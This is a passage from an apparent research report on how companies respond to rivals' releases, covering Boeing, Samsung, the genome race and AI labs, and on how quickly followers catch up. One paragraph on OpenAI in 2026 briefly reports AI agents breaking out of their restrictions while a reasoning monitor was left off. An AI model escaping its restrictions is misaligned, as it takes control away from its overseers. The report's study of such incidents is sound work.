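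However, a long programme can still contain hurried decisions, and an analyst quoted by Gulf Times said that Boeing had launched the MAX "in a panic". The total doesn't show whether the engineers spent their time on the right things. Boeing ran 2,000 hours of flight tests and still certified a system that could fail because of one sensor.

Others put more weight on Boeing's culture than on Airbus. After Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, its new president, Harry Stonecipher, said he wanted it "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024) describes how engineering came under stricter financial scrutiny, and how moving the headquarters from Seattle to Chicago separated top executives from the engineers. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares. For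 comparison, one analyst estimated in 2011 that developing a new plane would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined one $3 billion.

The 787 Dreamliner supports this explanation. Boeing began this all-new plane long before the A320neo, and regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Investigators found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA, much as they later did with the MAX. So Boeing could make such mistakes without a surprise from Airbus.

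The 787 also helps explain Boeing's decision in July 2011. The plane was years late and had cost billions, which made another new plane unattractive. According to FlightGlobal, Albaugh said that the technology for an all-new plane existed but that Boeing did not yet understand how to produce it, and that customers wanted certainty about delivery dates. American's order may have forced a choice that Boeing was already likely to make.

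One limitation of the House report is that the committee's Democratic staff wrote it. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). But many of the report's central facts come from Boeing's own emails and from interviews with its managers. Boeing (2020) replied that it had already adopted many of the recommendations from earlier reviews.

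Surprise probably determined which plane Boeing built and made the first months hectic. The later decisions that made MCAS dangerous seem to have resulted more from ordinary competition over cost and training, and from Boeing's existing tendency to cut costs.

### Samsung and an expected iPhone

Apple had released a new iPhone every September for several years, so even without inside information Samsung could predict roughly when the 2016 model would arrive. Lee and Lee report in *Samsung Exploding Battery Crisis Began With Rush to Beat iPhone* that Samsung managers heard early that year that the new iPhone would look like the previous two models and have no striking new features. The surprise, if there was one, was that it would be a weaker competitor than usual.

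Samsung's managers reportedly saw an opportunity and brought forward the launch of their own large phone, the Galaxy Note 7. Samsung unveiled it on 3 August 2016, ten days earlier in the year than the previous model, according to MacRumors (2016). MacRumors also reported that Samsung pushed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines even though the phone had many new features. One supplier complained that Samsung kept changing its mind about specifications, according to AppleInsider. The battery's capacity had also risen by about 17%, from 3,000 to 3,500 milliamp-hours.

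The phone went on sale on 19 August. Two weeks later, after 35 reported cases of batteries overheating or catching fire, Samsung announced a recall of all 2.5 million phones sold (9to5Mac's *Samsung’s exploding phones the result of a rush* gives the same figure). It then handed out replacements with batteries from a second supplier, but some of those caught fire too. Samsung stopped making the phone in October. The final American recall covered about 1.9 million phones, including replacements.

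In January 2017, Samsung and three outside firms announced the results of their separate investigations (Samsung, 2017). Batteries from the two suppliers had different faults. In the first supplier's batteries, the casing left too little room at one corner, which bent the negative electrode and could cause a short circuit. In the second supplier's, badly finished welds could pierce the layers separating the electrodes, and some batteries lacked a protective strip of tape. Samsung accepted responsibility for the specifications it had set and for failing to catch the faults.

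These findings explain how the phones caught fire, not why nobody noticed the faults in time, so they don't contradict the press account. But the evidence that haste was the reason is weak, because it comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report the other outlets repeated. MacRumors' *Samsung's Battery Crisis Began With Rumors of a 'Dull' iPhone* quotes Samsung's reply that it chose release dates according to when development was complete and the product was ready.

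Ten days is also a small change, and Samsung had already begun speeding up. Toh (2016), in *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple*, reported that the company had brought forward its main phone launches by roughly a month since 2015, so the rumours about a dull iPhone could explain only about a third of that shift. Launching earlier had also seemed to help Samsung earn its best quarterly profit in more than two years.

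Ten more days of ordinary use would probably not have revealed the battery fault. There were 35 cases among 2.5 million phones, or 14 per million. If testers had used 1,000 phones for as long as customers had, the chance of seeing even one failure would have been about 1.4%. Samsung's later investigation used more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. Cutting open or X-raying a sample of batteries could have found the faults much more cheaply, but whether Samsung did that before the launch depended on its testing methods as well as its schedule.

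The replacement phones show the danger of hurrying more clearly. Samsung, now under pressure from the recall rather than from Apple, switched suppliers within weeks, before it understood the original fault, and the second supplier had to produce many more batteries than planned.

If the press account is right, the Note 7 shows that an expected launch can cause haste. A company that knows a rival's launch date can try to beat it, as in the models of preemption, where firms act early because they expect a rival to move. Samsung also seems to have hurried because it thought it could get ahead, not because it feared being left behind. Its forecast was only partly right, since the iPhone 7 looked much like its predecessors but early demand exceeded analysts' expectations.

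### Celera and the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was an international, publicly funded effort to sequence human DNA, which means reading the order of its roughly three billion chemical letters. It began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years. His partner was Perkin-Elmer, which made the sequencing machines that many laboratories used.

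Venter's rivals already knew about his method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing. A laboratory breaks all the DNA into random fragments, reads them, and uses a computer to fit the overlapping pieces together. Venter's institute had sequenced a bacterium this way in 1995. In 1997 the geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Gene Myers proposed using the method on human DNA, and the scientist Phil Green published a rebuttal. The public project's leaders had therefore heard the case for the shotgun method and rejected it in favor of a slower one, which divided the DNA into large pieces of known position before sequencing each piece. But they had not expected a company with new, faster machines and hundreds of millions of dollars to try the shotgun method, and they learned of the plan only shortly before the public did.

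Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge so that the centre could sequence a third of the genome. The American part of the project then changed its targets twice in less than a year.

| Date of plan | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 1998 | None planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
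| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | Announced June 2000 | Announced April 2003 |

The main change was that laboratories would first produce a working draft, a rough version of almost the whole genome, instead of finishing each region before moving on. Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the American project, announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000, and both sides published in February 2001.

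The public draft was much worse than the finished sequence. It omitted about 10% of the part of the genome that contains most of the genes and had roughly 150,000 gaps. In many places the order or direction of the pieces was uncertain. The finished version, described in 2004, had 341 gaps, covered about 99% of the same part and contained around one error per 100,000 letters. The project had lowered the quality of the draft but kept its standard for the final sequence, which it still completed two years earlier than originally planned.

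The public project kept its commitment to open access during the race, and its laboratories continued to put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours, as they had agreed in 1996. Competition gave them another reason to publish quickly, since a company would find it harder to sell or patent what anyone could download. Openness also helped Celera, which added the public data to its own but restricted how others could use its results. Academic researchers could download limited amounts for free, but companies had to accept its terms. In 2002 leaders of the public project argued that Celera's published sequence had depended heavily on their work, but Celera's scientists disputed this.

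In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were already public. She estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The restrictions lasted only until the public project sequenced the same genes, which it had done by 2003. The project's hurry therefore benefited the public, because more genes might have stayed restricted for longer if it had slowed down to produce a better first version.

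The new schedule had causes besides Celera. Sequencing machines were improving, and public laboratories bought the same new model that Celera used. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran two of the largest public laboratories, had also proposed a faster, rougher approach in the mid-1990s, but the project had not adopted it. A plan for going faster therefore already existed when the surprise came, as with the Army's satellite rocket before Sputnik. The public project would probably have sped up somewhat anyway, but the Wellcome Trust's decision came within days and the new American targets within four months, so Celera almost certainly affected the timing.

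The surprise sped up the work and lowered its quality, but it didn't create a comparable danger. A gap in a DNA sequence can mislead a researcher or waste months of work, but laboratories could fill it later. The project also called its early version a draft, so users knew that it was incomplete, whereas most 737 MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

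## How have AI companies reacted to releases they did and did not expect?

Between 2022 and 2025, the same few AI companies faced both surprising and expected releases from their rivals. ChatGPT (November 2022) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) surprised most rivals. Rivals had long expected GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Competitors also knew that Google's Gemini 3 (November 2025) was coming, but many underestimated how good it would be.

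Some of these releases led a rival to declare a "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) describes this as telling employees to drop lower-priority tasks and focus on a single goal. Google declared one after ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared them after R1 and Gemini 3.

### ChatGPT and Google's code red

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The technology itself can't have surprised Google much, because Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the company already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. Google had let only a small number of people try LaMDA.

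Google learned less from ChatGPT about feasibility than about demand and how many errors the public would forgive. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, acknowledged that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have", as 9to5Google (2022) reported two weeks after the launch. At a staff meeting that month, an employee asked whether holding LaMDA back had been a missed opportunity. Dean replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. Evidence of demand affects a doubter in much the same way as evidence of feasibility, since a company that thought nobody would accept a flawed chatbot now had a reason to release one.

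Google's senior executives met to review the company's AI plans within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to a January 2023 *New York Times* report carried by Deccan Herald. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for several more meetings in December. Chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a code red, and the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Not all of this was a reaction to ChatGPT. Google already expected to show some of the products under review at its May conference, and it had presumably started work on those before ChatGPT came out.

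Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT. Bard ran on LaMDA, according to Fortune (2023), so Google was mostly releasing something it already had. According to Search Engine Land, Microsoft had planned to unveil a new version of its Bing search engine, with ChatGPT's technology, the next day. The surprise of ChatGPT explains why Google hurried that winter, but Google seems to have chosen the exact date to preempt a launch it expected, as Samsung reportedly tried to do with the iPhone.

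It is less clear how much ChatGPT sped up Bard's release. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). That would make the effect small, but Pichai was speaking almost three years afterwards, and Google's managers were still defending their caution in December 2022.

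### Did Google become less cautious?

The best evidence that a rival's release changed a company's attitude to risk comes from Google in these months. According to slides that the *New York Times* saw, Google made accuracy and safety priorities for the chatbot version of its search engine. For other products it set "a lower bar" and would try to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous content instead of preventing them. The newspaper also reported a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk that Google would accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

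*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that products still needed to score 100% on child safety. She said that for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and that this could be enough for a launch.

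Employees who tested Bard before its release found serious faults. One wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February another posted a message saying "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

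Gennai disputed this account. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The evidence is still fairly strong, because it includes slides and remarks from the time, and the remarks give a figure for the lower standard. But ChatGPT was not the only cause. As at Boeing, competition put more pressure on checks that were already weak. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, and two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Those older problems don't explain why Google changed its mind about LaMDA, though. Google had held the model back partly because of its errors, and a few months later it released a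 chatbot based on LaMDA that its own staff said had the same kind of errors.

### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said it had needed only a fraction of the chips that leading Western companies used.

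OpenAI had expected a competitor to catch up at about the time DeepSeek's R1 appeared, but had not expected the first to be Chinese. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, described the forecast at a conference in June 2025. Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI had told senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead, and R1 appeared about five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). Mulligan called the discovery that the first company to catch up was Chinese a "jarring moment". She gave this account months after R1's release, but it isn't an obvious excuse, since it concedes that OpenAI's lead was short.

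Close readers also had several warnings. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024. In late December it published a technical report on V3, the language model it built R1 on. In the report, DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and mentioned that it had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. A rival engineer who read the report would have known, almost four weeks before R1's release, that DeepSeek could train a strong model cheaply and was working on a reasoning model.

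Investors did not react until 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's app had already reached the top of Apple's App Store. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17% that day, wiping out nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Judging by share prices, R1 was a large surprise, but much of the information about cost had appeared in the V3 report a month earlier.

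In a public post that evening, a week after the release, Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised much better ones from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). He added, "we will pull up some releases," as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

It is hard to find a model that OpenAI clearly brought forward. It released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on schedule on 31 January, 11 days after R1. OpenAI had unveiled o3 and o3-mini on 20 December (Fortune, 2024), and Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks. In an online question session covered by The Decoder, Altman said the full o3 model was still "more than a few weeks, less than a few months" away.

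R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's secrecy. Unlike o1, it showed users its full reasoning. Asked in the question session whether OpenAI would do the same, Altman promised to show more of the reasoning soon and wrote "credit to r1 for updating us", according to VIVE. He also thought that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a different open-source strategy. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also quotes him as saying that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy was not its highest priority.

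In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely delayed its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and it released the models in August. The Chinese company Moonshot had released a popular open-weight model, Kimi K2, shortly before OpenAI announced the delay, and the Washington Times reports that some observers thought this had helped prompt it. If so, a rival's release gave OpenAI's testers more time, possibly because OpenAI didn't want to publish a model that would look weak beside Kimi K2.

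There is no evidence about R1 comparable to the documents from Google. That spring, the press reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests, but attributed this to competition in general rather than to R1.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5

Rivals knew for many months that OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. On 9 March 2023, a Microsoft Germany executive said it would arrive the following week, and OpenAI released it on 14 March. On the same day, Google announced AI writing tools for its office software and Anthropic introduced its chatbot, Claude. These products must already have been in development, but the two companies may have chosen the date because they expected GPT-4, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

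Google was already in a declared emergency when GPT-4 came out, and it is not known to have declared a new one. It opened Bard to the public a week after GPT-4's release, but had announced it five weeks before the release. Its plan for more than 20 products also predated GPT-4, going back to January or earlier. In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge its two AI divisions, Google Brain and DeepMind, possibly in response to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or both. The Verge's *Google needs to stop throwing good money after Bard*, published that May, treats ChatGPT, the new Bing and GPT-4 as a single series of problems for Google.

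The best-known call for caution after GPT-4 was an open letter on 22 March, which asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The major laboratories did not pause.

Altman announced in February 2025 that GPT-5 would arrive within months, so competitors had half a year to prepare for its release on 7 August. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) calls the model "long-anticipated" and the launch "rather underwhelming", since many users were disappointed. Shortly before the launch, Google gave some subscribers a stronger reasoning mode on 1 August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Google's next major model, Gemini 3, came 103 days after GPT-5. No rival is known to have declared an emergency between those two releases.

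These quiet reactions could mean that companies stay calm when they have been warned or, more simply, that GPT-5 did not threaten anyone very much. Companies can also start reacting to an expected release long before it happens. If Google hired more researchers in the spring of 2025 because it knew GPT-5 was coming, comparing its behaviour before and after 7 August would not show this. Expected releases may therefore cause more racing than they seem to.

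### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's second code red of 2025

OpenAI was already worried about its competitors before Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. It had declared a "code orange" in October, according to Datamation's *OpenAI Declares Code Red as Google's Gemini 3 Threatens ChatGPT*. In November, Altman warned staff in a memo to expect "rough vibes" and temporary economic headwinds because of Google's progress.

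Gemini 3's strength seems to have been less expected than its arrival. Google credited part of the improvement to pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that this surprised many people in the industry, who thought pre-training could produce little further improvement. It also mentions rumours that many of OpenAI's own large pre-training runs that year had produced no improvement. If the rumours were true, Gemini 3 was feasibility news for OpenAI, because it showed that pre-training could still produce gains that OpenAI had been failing to get.

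Altman declared the code red on 1 December, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that his memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to keep the code red in place for eight weeks. It postponed some work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and more of its work on advertising and a larger shopping service, even though it was counting on both advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030.

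OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. By 9to5Mac's dates, that was 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5. Tom Warren of The Verge, quoted by Windows Central, had reported that OpenAI first planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. If so, the launch moved by at most 20 days.

OpenAI denied that the model was a reaction. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". The company also said that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that the model must therefore have been complete before the code red.

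OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, since nobody could have trained and tested such a model in the 23 days between the two releases. But OpenAI could have brought the release forward if the model was nearly ready. Simo's denial and Warren's report could both be true, because OpenAI could have moved the date in November, during the almost two weeks between Gemini 3's release and the code red. However, OpenAI also told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3. That is hard to reconcile with Warren's report, which relies on unnamed sources.

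Evidence for a change in caution is weak. Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the model and said it was safer than earlier ones on almost every measure, including how it dealt with users' mental health. OpenAI was then facing several lawsuits over suicides, so it had an obvious reason to say this. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) also reports that the company delayed its adults-only features from December to early 2026 while it worked on telling teenagers from adults. The code red therefore didn't override every safety check. By delaying agents, it may even have slowed a product riskier than the chatbot.

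OpenAI has since played down how unusual the alarm was. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had declared others when it wanted "this focusing effort on one particular topic". Altman confirmed that one followed DeepSeek's rise and said they usually lasted six or eight weeks, according to Okemwa, in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*. He expected to declare one "once, maybe twice a year for a long time". At that rate, OpenAI would spend six to 16 weeks of each year in a code red. A code red is therefore good evidence that managers wanted to change priorities, but weaker evidence that they were shocked.

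### Surprise, lost users or lost rank?

| Release | What rivals knew beforehand | First response | Brought forward or put aside | Evidence on caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Knew the technology, not the demand | Google executives met in under 2 weeks; Bard announced after 68 days | Google's chatbot, perhaps by a few months | Fairly strong: Google lowered its standards for some products |
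| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Expected it; date public 5 days ahead | New products from Google and Anthropic the same day | Nothing known beyond Google's existing code red | None specific to GPT-4 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | V3 report in December; few expected a Chinese company | Altman's reply after 7 days; a code red | More visible reasoning; no model clearly earlier | No clear change |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Expected it for six months | Competing releases in the week before | Nothing known | None |
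| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | Expected it, but not its strength | Code red after 13 days; GPT-5.2 after 23 | GPT-5.2 reportedly earlier; advertising, shopping and agents later | Weak and disputed |

Surprise seems to explain only part of the pattern, even though the strong reactions followed the three releases that contained one. OpenAI's "code orange" began before Gemini 3 came out, so the model's unexpected strength can't explain all of that reaction. R1 was not entirely unexpected, since it caught up within the period that OpenAI had forecast. The two releases without a surprise may have caused little alarm for other reasons, since Google was already in an emergency when GPT-4 arrived and GPT-5 disappointed many users.

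Losing the lead to a competitor's model explains the reactions less well. OpenAI declared a code red over R1 even though R1 only matched o1 and OpenAI had already shown the stronger o3. After Gemini 3, OpenAI had fallen behind on many benchmarks, but Altman wrote in his memo that a model due the following week already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. If losing the lead had been the main problem, that release would have largely solved it. Yet Altman planned for eight weeks of work and wrote that the ChatGPT product still needed major improvements.

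The companies had not lost many users either. When Google declared its code red, ChatGPT was only a few weeks old and threatened Google's $149 billion-a-year search business but had not visibly damaged it. In November 2025, ChatGPT's website had 5.84 billion visits, down from about 6 billion in October, while Gemini's had 1.35 billion, up by roughly 170 million. The similar size of the two changes doesn't prove that people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, and ChatGPT still had more than four times as many visits. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's figures less than OpenAI had feared.

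The best explanation is probably that each company feared losing users of its main product. In all three cases, the company's customers could easily switch to the rival's product, and the company reacted before it could know how many would. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman compares new competitors to a pandemic that a company must fight at once, and quote him as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." Fear of losing users would also explain why OpenAI put aside future sources of revenue in December 2025 to work on the product that people already used.

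Surprise may still matter by making this fear worse. A company that expects a product can estimate how many customers it might lose and prepare a reply, while one caught off guard has to allow for much larger losses. Five releases aren't enough to separate the effect of surprise from that of fear, particularly as the reactions overlap and come from only two companies.

A surprise that threatened no company's customers would help separate the effect of surprise from the effect of commercial threat. OpenAI's gold-medal result on the Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025 comes close, because it surprised many people but OpenAI had no plans to release the model soon. No competitor is known to have declared an emergency. But this is also a weak test, because Google had reached the same standard and so had little reason to fear falling behind.

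### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI again dropped projects to catch up with a competitor, this time without a sudden shock. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6 about a month later. By August OpenAI was also behind in revenue, with about $40 billion annualised compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Heath interviewed Altman and other OpenAI leaders for that *Time* article. Altman admitted that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in both products and pre-training research.

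OpenAI cut back its video generator, Sora, and its web browser, Atlas, to put more people and computing power into its programming tool, Codex. Altman also asked employees to reduce side projects and compete with Anthropic for business customers, according to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. These measures resemble a code red, but Anthropic had been gaining business customers for more than a year, so its success was hardly a surprise.

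The episode also complicates the explanation based on lost users. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen by two thirds, from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion. But it was growing more slowly than a competitor, had fallen in commercial rank and risked losing future customers. A loss of commercial rank is harder to separate from a loss of customers than a fall in benchmark rank is, because a company falls behind in revenue when customers choose a competitor.

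OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages after the US government asked it to limit access at first to trusted partners so that officials could assess what the model could do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #77* that the request mirrored an earlier one to Anthropic, and that the public release followed on 9 July. According to The Information, Altman told employees that a staggered release was the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible. A company that wants to respond quickly to a rival now has to allow for such a delay.

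OpenAI then paused training of stronger models that summer after some of its AI agents broke out of their restrictions. 凤凰网's summary of Heath's article reports that the company already had a tool that could have given warning by monitoring the models' reasoning, but had not switched it on because it had underestimated what the models could do. OpenAI also held back its next model, Astra, until new safety measures were ready. It slowed down because of its own accident rather than a rival's release, even though it had fallen behind and was under more commercial pressure than in December 2025.

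Other evidence from the same months suggests less caution. The *Financial Times* reported that in late July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and moved senior members into groups working on separate risks such as biology and hacking. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, moving specialists into other teams could weaken their work or bring it closer to the people building the models. OpenAI said a series of executive departures at the time was part of streamlining before selling shares to the public, so competition with Anthropic may not have been the main reason for the reorganisation.

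## How quickly do followers catch up with a breakthrough?

How long a leader stays ahead depends on what its rivals can learn from it and on what they have already built. In most industries, the learning alone takes a long time. A 1985 survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield found that, on average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about what it was and how it worked within about a year.

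These figures measure how long rivals took to learn of a project, and they then needed more time to build their own version. The figures also suggest that shorter projects are more likely to surprise rivals. If a project takes four years, rivals will usually hear of it before it is half finished. The OpenAI team behind the Olympiad model needed only a few months, so at the pace Mansfield found, it would have finished long before the news leaked.

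Rivals can learn faster from an AI model than from a factory process, because they can try the model as soon as it goes on sale. AI developers have often matched a competitor's model in less time than the firms in Mansfield's survey took to find out about a competitor's product.

### Five ways a lead erodes

Surprise affects some routes to catching up much more than others:

| Route | When it opens | What surprise changes |
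|---|---|---|
| Feasibility news | When rivals see the result | Rivals that doubted the goal start work or add resources |
| Published methods | When the leader publishes | Nothing |
| Staff moves | All the time | Rivals may recruit harder |
| Distillation (training on a rival's outputs) | When outsiders can use the model | Little, though alarmed rivals may do more of it |
| Work already under way | Before the breakthrough | If few rivals expected the advance, few have such work |

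Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success makes others realise they can do it too. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, although it knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Because the team had some hints about the method as well as proof that the goal was reachable, the case doesn't show how much the proof alone helped.

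Published methods and staff moves can help the leader as well as the followers. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, and that some of their technical advances, which American companies can also use, are now industry standards. Researchers also move in both directions, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

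A follower that knew the whole recipe for a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. In practice, it also has to find out what works. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy the recipe.

### What distillation can copy

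Most people in the industry now use "distillation" loosely to mean training one model on another's answers to a large number of questions. This doesn't take much data. DeepSeek improved several smaller models with 800,000 examples from R1, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 4 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the R1 examples.

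Distillation copies some abilities better than others. One of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 93% on a standard set of maths problems, close to R1's 97%. It scored only 49% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. Someone who looked only at the maths score would think the small model had almost caught up.

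Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by the factor of roughly ten that separates many Chinese developers from the American leaders. A follower also needs to do its own trial-and-error training for its model to reason well in many different settings, and it can't distil a model the leader hasn't released.

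### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure a follower's lag is to find the earliest leading model that scored at least as well as the follower's on the same index, then count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks.

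The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI instead use a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In the version used by CAISI (2026), a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, scoring 400 points higher multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

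| Follower | Compared with | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Best closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months (Epoch AI) |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Best closed models | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) |
| Chinese models since 2023 | US models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US models | CAISI's tests | 8 months (CAISI) |
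| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US models | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US models | CAISI's tests | 6 months (CAISI) |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test of whether open-weight models had caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the estimates from resampling the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

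The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months.

### Why matching a benchmark is not enough

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, so its score may rise more than its general ability. Private tests are harder to prepare for. CAISI found the Chinese model V4 Pro five percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of software repairs (74% against 79%), but 16 points behind on a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language (44% against 60%). CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look weak.

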